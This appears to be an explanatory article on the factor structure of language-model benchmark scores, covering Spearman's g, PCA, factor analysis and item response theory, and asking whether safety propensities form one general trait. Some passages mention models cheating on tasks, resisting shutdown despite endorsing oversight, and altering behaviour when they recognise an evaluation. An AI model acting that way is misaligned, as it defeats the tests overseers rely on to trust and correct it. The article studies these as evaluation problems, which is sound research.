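# The factor structure of capability and propensity scores across language models

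## What capability scores, propensity scores and latent traits are

The factor structure of a set of test scores is the pattern in which the scores rise and fall together across test-takers. Psychologists have studied such patterns in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of that work concerns what models can do. A newer and less settled line of work concerns how they behave, including whether they tell the truth, refuse dangerous requests, flatter their users or cheat on tasks. It is still an open question whether a model that scores well on one of these behaviours tends to score well on the others.

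### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. Mathematics is the usual example. Researchers measure a capability by running the model on a benchmark, which Kearns (2025) defines in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* as a curated selection of questions and answers. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the reference answers. Greater mathematical ability never lowers the expected score on a mathematics benchmark.

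The score is still only evidence about the capability. Kearns lists several reasons it can mislead: the model may have seen the questions during training, the benchmark may include wrong answers, and a trivial change, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift the results considerably. Someone who wants an AI system to file a tax return cares whether it can do arithmetic in general, beyond the benchmark's questions. Psychologists call the match between a measurement and what it is meant to measure construct validity, and achieving it is at least as hard for behaviour as for mathematics.

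A propensity is what a model tends to do when several behaviours are open to it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a capability, which is what a system can do. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and the user replies, without offering any argument, that the answer is wrong. The model has shown that it can produce the right answer, and how often it then gives that answer up is a propensity. Researchers call this kind of deference to the user sycophancy. A propensity can also make a model do badly at work that is well within its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias will make it assign the work badly, even if its scheduling skill improves.

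The maths benchmark has an answer key, but the pushback test has only a partial one. If the original question was factual, a researcher can automatically count how often the model reverses its answer, but someone must decide what rate is good before that count can be used as a score. The ideal rate is zero only if users offer no real evidence when they push back. Sometimes they do, and a model that never changes its answer is also flawed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities on this basis. They argue that more of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong and so needs a different formal model.

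Many tests have no factual answer to check. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) contains 904 scenarios that put models under some kind of pressure. In one, a user defends a business with poor unit economics by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it reverses itself because of the claimed credentials. Another language model, the judge model, scores the conversation from 1 to 5 against these written criteria. Petrova and Burden checked the judge by having five people rate each of 50 conversations. The human scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's, but the people and the judge often disagreed about which of the listed faults the model had committed.

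Refusal shows even more clearly that a benchmark's designer decides which behaviour counts as correct. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats models as test-takers and safe responses as correct answers. Refusing generally counts as correct on benchmarks of harmful requests, while answering counts as correct on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would therefore get full marks on the harmful requests and none on the harmless ones, even though it behaved the same way on both.

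People often call good behaviour across tests of this kind "alignment", meaning roughly that a model acts as its developers and users intend and avoids harm. Romero and colleagues prefer "propensity" because it is more flexible and less loaded. A researcher can use it to record that a model tends to defer, or to take risks, without first deciding whether that is good.

### Models in the place of people

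The analyses all start from a score table, with one row for each model and one column for each test. The table in Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 capability benchmarks. Only 42 percent of its cells have scores, because nobody runs every old model on every new test. Petrova and Burden's table covers 24 models and 37 behaviours. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

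Each row is one model's profile. To learn whether scores on two tests are related across models, a researcher computes the correlation between their columns, a number between −1 and 1. The correlation is positive when models that score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other, negative when they tend to score below average on the other, and close to zero when the scores have no linear relation.

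Krakauer points out that psychologists sample people from a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make the columns of a capability table correlate. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text and work towards benchmarks they already know. Many of the models are also related to each other. Petrova and Burden's 24 models come from nine companies, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated test-takers would.

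### Spearman's general intelligence

A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how scores on several tests vary together. The idea goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's standing at school with their ability to tell apart two nearly identical sensations. His best data came from a boys' preparatory school. He tested the boys' hearing by playing two tones on a monochord, a stringed instrument whose pitch he could change by a small, known amount, and having each boy write down which was higher. He graded these tests long before he received the boys' school ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, so the ranks could not influence his grading. He corrected the ranks for age and also obtained a ranking of the boys' musical talent. Thirty-three boys gave complete results, and the main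 correlation is based on the 22 of them who took music lessons.

These are the correlations he observed between the six measures:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists now call a positive manifold. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek also tended to be good at hearing which of two tones was higher, a task with no obvious connection to grammar. Spearman also noticed that classics has the highest correlations with everything else, that French comes next, and that the values shrink fairly steadily towards the bottom right. He explained this by supposing that all the activities draw on one common source to different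 degrees. After correcting for measurement error, he put the share of the common source at 99 percent for classics and 49 percent for music. He called this source general intelligence, the general factor, or *g*.

Spearman was more cautious about the cause of the pattern than about the pattern itself. He wrote that the activities were "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he left the nature of that function out of the paper and asked for much more evidence before anyone accepted the principle. He also found that two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than general intelligence could explain, as did two French exercises, so even in this small school there were narrower groupings beneath the general one. He did not extend the idea to character. When he discussed selecting people for posts, he listed honesty and zeal among the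 qualities to weigh alongside general intelligence.

Twenty-two boys is a small sample, but later researchers have found the same pattern in many test batteries and populations, as Krakauer recounts. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* describes it as a consistent result for cognitive tests of virtually all sorts, and cites work suggesting that it extends to other domains. The paper also explains that when all the tests correlate positively with one another, each must also correlate positively with the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. A researcher can therefore always compute a "general" score from such tests, whatever produced the correlations.

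### A pattern between test-takers, or a part inside one

General intelligence in Spearman's statistical sense is a property of a group, because one boy's six results can't be correlated with one another without other boys' results. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity inside the person that causes the scores to correlate. Researchers can accept psychometric *g* without accepting psychological *g*. Godfrey Thomson, the best-known doubter of psychological *g*, proposed that the mind consists of many small, independent units and that any test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of units. If most tests draw on many units, nearly all of them will overlap, which produces a positive manifold (positive correlations among the tests) even though none of the units is general.

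*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* supports the same conclusion with daily measurements of healthy younger adults. Researchers could not use a person's unusually good day on one task to predict how that person would do on other tasks that day, unless they had already measured how that person's scores varied together. The general factor was weaker within persons than between them. One plausible reason is that some sources of differences between people, such as years of schooling, barely change from day to day.

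For language models, the two readings may differ even more. Suppose one company spends heavily on safety and trains its models separately against lying, flattery and help with weapons, while a rival neglects all three. Across the two companies' models, the three scores will rise and fall together and a general factor will emerge, even if the three behaviours have unrelated causes inside each model. Conversely, if every model had the same internal mechanism for honesty, at the same strength, it would create no differences between models and so would not show up in the correlations. Krakauer similarly distinguishes, for capability scores, a shared mechanism of inference from the more trivial effects of shared training text and steady improvement over time. Researchers cannot tell these apart from scores alone. They have to change a model and see which behaviours change, or examine its internal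 workings.

### The question and what hangs on it

In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis of shared traits. If good behaviour comes from broad tendencies of the whole model rather than separate skills at separate tasks, scores on very different alignment tests should correlate positively across models. They found that the correlations were positive but weak. Petrova and Burden asked whether alignment has a general factor comparable to *g*, and concluded that it does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that no single safety ability could summarise their benchmarks. The three studies used different models and different tests, which may partly explain why their results disagree.

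How models should be tested depends on whether alignment is one trait or several. If it is close to one trait, a short set of tests could replace a long one, and a model's score on that trait would help predict its behaviour in untested situations. This matters because developers cannot train or test a model for every situation it will meet. If alignment is several traits, a single safety score misleads. Two models could have the same average while one is truthful but easy to talk into dangerous help, and the other refuses reliably but flatters its users. Neither a hospital nor a chemical supplier should choose between them by the average. Yet Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety benchmark results already feed into leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

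The number of traits also matters to regulators. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate wider norms. The Code's text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do). It also exempts developers from publishing certain safety summaries when all their models count as similarly safe or safer. Such a comparison could rest on one number if there were only one trait, but with several, a new model might be safer than an old one in some respects and less safe in others.

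Either answer would describe how a model behaves on tests, which does not by itself show what it wants. Petrova and Burden put models under pressure in their scenarios because a model may endorse human oversight when asked about it and still resist a shutdown that would stop it reaching a goal. But a simulated shutdown is also a test, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model which recognises an evaluation could alter its behaviour selectively while keeping a plausible overall score. Something like good aims, a collection of trained habits, or skill at noticing tests could each produce high marks for honesty, refusal and acceptance of correction, with the same correlations between them.

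## How a common factor is extracted from a table of model scores

All three of those studies used a few standard statistical methods to draw conclusions about common factors from a table of scores. To see how these methods work, suppose a researcher runs 25 models on four tests. Test A measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, test B how often it refuses dangerous requests, test C how often it makes false statements, and test D how often it cheats on coding tasks.

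### From raw scores to correlations

The researcher first adjusts the scores so that higher means better behaviour on every test. Test B is already scored that way. The other three count failures, so she subtracts each rate from 100, and a model that abandons 30 percent of its correct answers now scores 70. This step can require judgement, since refusing counts as good behaviour on some benchmarks and bad on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that researchers must decide which direction is better on each test before averaging the scores, since tests scored in opposite directions partly cancel out.

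Next she standardises each column by subtracting the average across models from every score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread. If the average on test A is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a score of 70 becomes +1. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that the method finds the combinations of columns with the most variance, and that variance depends on the units of measurement. Take four unrelated tests, three with a standard deviation of 5 points and one with a standard deviation of 20. Their variances are 25, 25, 25 and 400. Without standardising, the first component would consist of the widest test alone and account for 84 percent of the total variance, even though the tests are unrelated.

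The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. Four tests give six correlations, and 37 tests give 666. The researcher arranges them in a square table, the correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, where each test is paired with itself. If she wants to study safety apart from capability, she may first subtract the part of each score that capability predicts.

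Real score tables also have gaps. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to estimate the missing scores, which made up less than 1 percent of their data. This does little harm when only a few cells are missing, but filling half a table this way would add many estimated scores that already fit a small number of components.

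### The first component, its share and its loadings

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the tests with weighted sums of them. The researcher looks for the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model. Larger weights would always give more variance, so she requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Jolliffe and Cadima show that the best weights *w* then satisfy an equation involving the correlation matrix *R*:

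*R w = λ w*

Multiplying the weights by the matrix scales every weight by the same number, λ. The set of weights is called an eigenvector, and λ is its eigenvalue. λ is also the variance of the weighted sum, so the first component has the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of *k* tests add up to *k*, and the first component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by *k*.

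Suppose all four tests correlate with one another at 0.7. Equal weights of ½ solve the equation. Every row of the matrix contains one 1 and three 0.7s, so multiplying it by the weights gives ½ × (1 + 3 × 0.7), or ½ × 3.1. The eigenvalue is 3.1 and the share is 3.1/4, or 77.5 percent. For *k* tests that all correlate at the same positive *r*, the largest eigenvalue is

*λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r*

and each of the others is 1 − *r*, as Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021) set out in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*. At *r* = 0.1 the largest eigenvalue of four tests is 1.3, a share of 32.5 percent. That may sound substantial, but four completely unrelated tests give 25 percent, because every component then has an eigenvalue of 1.

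The share also depends on the number of tests. Dividing the formula by *k* gives *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, which falls towards *r* as the number of tests grows. Twenty tests that correlate at 0.1 have a first share of 14.5 percent, less than half the share for four tests with the same correlations. Two studies with different numbers of tests can therefore report very different shares for equally related behaviours.

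A test's loading on the component is the correlation between the two, and it equals the test's weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. With all correlations between tests at 0.7, each loading is ½ × √3.1, or 0.88. With correlations of 0.1, each loading is still 0.57. It is this high for tests that barely correlate because each test makes up a quarter of the sum it is compared with. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima note, so one program may give four positive loadings where another gives four negative ones.

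The weights also give each model a score on the first component. A model with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2 gets half their total, 1.6, which a researcher would report as the model's "general" score.

### Unequal correlations

Real correlations are never all the same. If *r̄* is their mean, the formula becomes a lower bound:

*λ₁ ≥ 1 + (k − 1)r̄*

If every test gets the same weight, 1/√*k*, the variance of the weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix divided by *k*, which equals 1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1, so its variance, λ₁, is at least 1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*. Rearranging this bound shows that a reported eigenvalue of λ₁ implies a mean correlation of at most (λ₁ − 1)/(*k* − 1).

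Six invented patterns for four tests show how much the first share conceals:

| Correlations among the tests | Mean | Lower bound on first share | All four eigenvalues | Actual first share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 25% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
| All 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.5% | 1.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 32.5% |
| All 0.7 | 0.7 | 77.5% | 3.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 77.5% |
| A, B and C at 0.6 with one another; D unrelated | 0.3 | 47.5% | 2.2, 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 55% |
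| A with B, and C with D, at 0.6; other pairs at −0.3 | 0 | 25% | 2.2, 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 55% |
| A with B, and C with D, at 0.8; other pairs at 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 45% |

In two of these patterns, the first component explains 55 percent of the variance and the eigenvalues are identical, but the models differ. When D is unrelated to the other scores, the component is a general score for A, B and C, and D has a loading of zero. When the cross-correlations are negative, A and B load at +0.74 and C and D at −0.74, so the component is a trade-off in which models that do well on A and B tend to do badly on C and D. Stepanov and colleagues prove that the first eigenvalue can be large even when the mean correlation is zero, provided the correlations vary widely enough.

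Reversing the direction in which a test is scored changes the signs of its correlations and loadings but leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so researchers can't tell from the first factor's share of the variance alone whether models that behave well on one test also behave well on the others. The share is evidence of generally good behaviour only if the researcher fixed the scoring directions beforehand and the loadings agree in sign.

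The pattern in which two pairs of tests correlate at 0.8 contains two unrelated traits of equal strength. The first factor still explains 45 percent of the variance, compared with 25 percent when all the tests are unrelated. Only the second eigenvalue, which is as large as the first, shows that there is a second trait.

### Chance and the number of components

With 25 models, the correlation between two unrelated tests varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. PCA fits its weights to the same scores, so these chance correlations inflate the first component's share of the variance.

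With only two models, one is above average on each test and the other is equally far below it. Every correlation between tests is then +1 or −1, and a single component captures all of the variance, whatever the tests measure. Jolliffe and Cadima explain that when there are more tests than models, *n* models leave at most *n* − 1 components with any variance, because standardising makes each column average zero. The largest component must therefore capture at least 1/(*n* − 1) of the total. With five models, that is at least 25 percent, even on a hundred unrelated tests.

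Larger tables have the same problem to a lesser degree. For *n* models and *k* unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue is near (1 + √(*k*/*n*))², according to random matrix theory. With 25 models and 36 tests, that is 4.84, or about 13 percent of the variance. With unlimited models, it would be 1, or less than 3 percent.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with this chance level. The researcher fills perhaps a thousand tables of the same shape with random numbers and computes the eigenvalues of each. Starting with the largest, she compares each real eigenvalue with the random eigenvalues of the same rank. In the usual version, she keeps components until one has an eigenvalue that fails to exceed the 95th percentile of the random ones. An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which is too lenient because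 chance alone pushes the first few above 1. Researchers also commonly keep enough components to reach 70 percent of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective.

In the running example, random scores would usually produce a first eigenvalue above 1.3, so the researcher could not tell four tests that correlate at 0.1 from four that are unrelated. With several thousand models, an eigenvalue of 1.3 would easily pass parallel analysis, although the component's share of the variance would be only 32.5 percent. Parallel analysis checks whether a component exceeds chance, and a weak component can pass if there are enough models.

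A permutation test follows the same logic but reuses the real scores. The researcher shuffles each column separately, so that one model's honesty score ends up beside another model's refusal score, then recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. Shuffling removes the correlations between tests but preserves each test's distribution of scores, which helps when most models score close to 100. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that this version keeps too many components when there are far fewer models than items. Both versions assume the models are unrelated. If a table includes several near-copies of one model, their shared profile can produce a component that passes the test even though it reflects no wider pattern.

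### Factor analysis

PCA has no term for error. Kearns points out that, read as a model of common factors, it assumes that all variance is shared and none comes from the quirks of a single test, such as its phrasing or required answer format. Factor analysis does include such a term. With a single common factor *f*, each standardised score is

*z = wf + e*

where *w* is the test's loading and *e* is everything peculiar to that test, including plain measurement error. The method assumes that the *e* terms of different tests are unrelated. The common factor must then account for all the correlations, and the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings.

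Factor analysis and principal component analysis (PCA) give different percentages of variance explained for the same data. If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, each loading in factor analysis is √0.7, or 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70 percent of the variance, while the first principal component accounts for 77.5 percent. The gap is much wider at a correlation of 0.1, where factor analysis gives 10 percent and PCA gives 32.5 percent, and for unrelated tests the figures are 0 and 25 percent. Adachi and Trendafilov (2018) prove in *Some Inequalities Contrasting Principal Component and Factor Analyses Solutions* that PCA extracts more common "information" from a data set than factor analysis does, while factor analysis fits the data better. When the correlations are weak and there are few tests, a reader needs to know which method produced a percentage to interpret it.

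*Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) describes the classical way to estimate the loadings. The researcher replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of how much variance that test shares with the rest. The initial estimate is based on how well the other tests predict it. The researcher then computes loadings from the largest eigenvalues of this reduced matrix, uses the loadings to improve the estimates on the diagonal, and repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

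Unlike PCA, a factor model can fail to fit the data. If each correlation is the product of two tests' loadings, then for any four tests the product of the A–B and C–D correlations must equal the product of A–C and B–D, and also that of A–D and B–C. Spearman's school marks come fairly close, with products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47 for classics, French, English and mathematics. The invented pattern with two unrelated pairs gives 0.64, 0 and 0, so no single factor could have produced it.

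Shalizi argues that researchers should use checks of this kind rather than judge a factor model by the variance it explains. He cites simulations in which factor models easily explained 40 or 50 percent of the variance in data with no factor structure.

RMSEA and CFI are two common measures of fit. RMSEA measures how far the model's implied correlations are from the observed ones, and by convention a value below 0.06 is a close fit. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the tests are unrelated. Researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.95, though Kearns also gives 0.90 as an acceptable minimum.

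If one factor fits badly, the researcher adds more. With two or more factors, she can rotate the axes, which changes every loading without changing the fit, so she picks the rotation that is easiest to interpret. Some rotations force the factors to be uncorrelated. Others, such as the oblimin rotation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, allow correlated factors, so models high on one factor may also tend to be high on another.

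She must also decide how much to specify in advance. An exploratory analysis estimates every loading freely. In a confirmatory analysis, she first fixes some loadings at zero, such as the loading of a flattery test on a refusal factor, and then checks whether the resulting model fits the data.

### Item response theory

The methods so far treat a test score as a single number. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the individual questions, or items. In the two-parameter model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model passes an item is

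*P = σ(a(θ − b))*

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's latent trait. The difficulty *b* is the level of the trait at which the model passes half the time, and the discrimination *a* is how steeply the probability rises around that level. A model with θ = 2 facing an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1 passes with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. On a refusal benchmark, an item with high *b* is a dangerous request that only the strictest models refuse. Kearns uses a version with a third parameter, which stops the curve from falling below the rate that a model would reach by guessing.

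A computer estimates the traits and the item parameters together from the table of passes and failures. Unlike simple percentages, the estimated traits remain on a common scale even when different models have answered different items. The small number of models is a weakness because, by chance, every model that passes an item may have a higher estimated trait than every model that fails it. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and *a* grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevent this by adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values back.

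The multidimensional extension gives each model several traits:

*P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)*

Each item now has a separate discrimination for every trait, and *d* represents how easy the item is. Because the terms are added together, a model's strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another. Extra traits generally improve the fit to answers already in the table, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked how well each version predicted the answers of models they had left out.

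The preferred method for the main analysis was to estimate one trait per benchmark with the two-parameter model, then run a factor analysis on the table of estimates. This works if no item draws on more than one trait. If a question rewarded both refusing and telling the truth, the trait estimate would already mix the two before the factor analysis began.

### What a dominant component leaves open

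A component's share of the variance depends on which tests the researcher chose. The encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis* (2004) describes components as "statistical artifacts unique to the set of observed variables". Suppose honesty and refusal are unrelated traits, and tests of the same trait correlate at 0.8. With five tests of each, the first component explains 42 percent of the variance. With nine tests of honesty and one of refusal, it explains 74 percent for the same models.

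The choice of models matters too, so Ruan and colleagues describe in detail how they selected both the models and the tests. Kearns doubts that language models form a population from which anyone can draw a representative sample, partly because companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. He also warns that a dominant factor may be a proxy for model size. Noisy scoring can weaken the correlations between tests, and using the same judge model for several tests can strengthen them.

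A one-factor pattern would not establish a single cause, even if it survived every change of tests and models. Shalizi calls Spearman's inference from the pattern of school marks to one general factor logically fallacious, because other models imply the same pattern. One of them, Thomson's theory of many small mental units, can reproduce the invented example exactly. Suppose 100 small, independent habits affect how a model behaves, and each test score is the sum of 70 of them picked at random. Any two tests then share 49 habits on average, since 70 percent of 70 is 49, and they correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. Four such tests have a first eigenvalue of about 3.1 and a first share of about 77.5 percent. Given enough models, parallel analysis would keep one component and a one-factor model would fit closely, though no single habit accounts for more than one seventieth of the variance in any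 test.

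## The common factor in capability scores and its possible causes

Researchers have found that the first factor explains a share of the variance close to that 77.5 percent in several tables of real capability scores. But the earliest factor study of language models reported three factors.

### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The models ranged in size from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. A rule that weighs fit against simplicity suggested three factors. A comprehension factor, with high loadings on tasks such as summarising news articles, explained 33 percent of the variance. A language-modelling factor, for predicting the next word in ordinary text, explained 31 percent. A reasoning factor,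 covering mathematics and abstract patterns, explained 17 percent.

The factor model fitted the data poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which Burnell and colleagues expected with such a small sample. They also ran a Bayesian version of the analysis, which copes better with small samples. It grouped the tasks in much the same way, and they concluded that language models' capabilities are not monolithic.

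Their data would also support a general factor, though. They used a rotation that allows factors to correlate, which spreads the variance shared by all the tests across several factors. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. With 27 tests and a mean correlation of 0.56, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix must be at least 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6. In a principal component analysis, the first component would therefore have explained at least about 58 percent of the variance.

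Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer builds in the same way at several sizes, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The main analysis included only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 percent of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97 percent.

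Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and removed redundant ones until 591 remained. They tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable fit. A simpler factor model did fit, with a general factor that had an average loading of 0.81 across the tests and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call this general factor achievement, because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

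### Newer models and harder tests

Newer benchmarks ask models to repair software, operate a computer or solve very hard mathematics. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the first component captures only about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

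The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights to understanding video and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern of weights as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

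Some benchmarks had to have negative weights, because any component uncorrelated with an all-positive first component must have weights of both signs. Claude's high scores on the component mean that it is better at computer tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its overall level would predict. This doesn't mean that training a model for either group of tasks makes it worse at the other. The component also describes models from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic may have changed its priorities since.

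*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

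*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes a snapshot of the same leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Of 421 configurations with enough scores, the main analysis used the 96 with results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4 percent of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, whereas random data would rarely produce one above 1.79. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

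### Why the shares differ

The reported shares run from a third to nine tenths:

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, three rotated factors | 33% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Standard benchmarks | PCA | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of common variance |
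| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | PCA after filling gaps | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79.4% |

Some of the spread in these percentages comes from the method alone. Ilić and Gignac reported that their general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. The mean correlation in their table was 0.73, so with 12 tests the first principal component would have accounted for at least 75 percent. Zhu also ran a factor analysis with three factors, and the largest accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance, which is the variance that the tests share. The 79.4 percent is a share of all the variance. With only one factor, the share of common variance would have been 100 percent by definition.

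The common factor should also explain a smaller share of the variance in scores when the tests are more varied. Epoch's collection includes vision tests, a factory-building game and long computer tasks, whereas Krakauer's five benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or coding in text.

Researchers also handle missing scores differently. Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This can exaggerate the common pattern by smoothing out a model's peculiarities, or blur it when the similar models are a poor match. Zhu dropped every incomplete row. The 96 configurations that remained are a less typical sample, because they are the ones on which somebody had run the most expensive tests.

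The result can also depend on what counts as a row in the data. When Zhu kept one row per model instead of one per configuration, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Because such choices can change the share this much, the gap between Epoch's 50 percent and Krakauer's 90 percent is weak evidence of how general the models are.

### What a single factor leaves out

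Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything beyond general capability. Four of the twelve benchmarks covered paid work: GDPval, which imitates professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks; and two benchmarks of customer-service agents. Two reasonable ways of testing the question produced opposite results.

In the structural test, the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole table. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but those factors were strongly correlated and the estimates were imprecise.

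The predictive test hid one work benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors, re-estimated each time without the hidden benchmark, explained 81 percent. The improvement was small, but its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

Both results can be right because extra factors can reliably improve prediction with far less shared variance than a second factor needs to pass parallel analysis. With 96 rows, passing required an eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91, less than the variance of a single benchmark. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. However, the advantage disappeared when Zhu replaced linear regression with methods based on decision trees, which predicted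 the work benchmarks less well overall.

A single retained factor therefore doesn't make the individual tests redundant. The same would hold for safety tests, where the small share of variance the factor doesn't explain could reflect the behaviour a particular user most needs to know about.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, and the scores still rise together.

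In the deep world, progress on tasks that developers can train for should carry over to tasks they have not thought of. In the contingent world, developers must train for each improvement on each benchmark separately. Models could still become very general, but only while developers had the money and data to keep adding skills.

AI history offers examples of both narrow and broad capability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained mainly to predict the next word in web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

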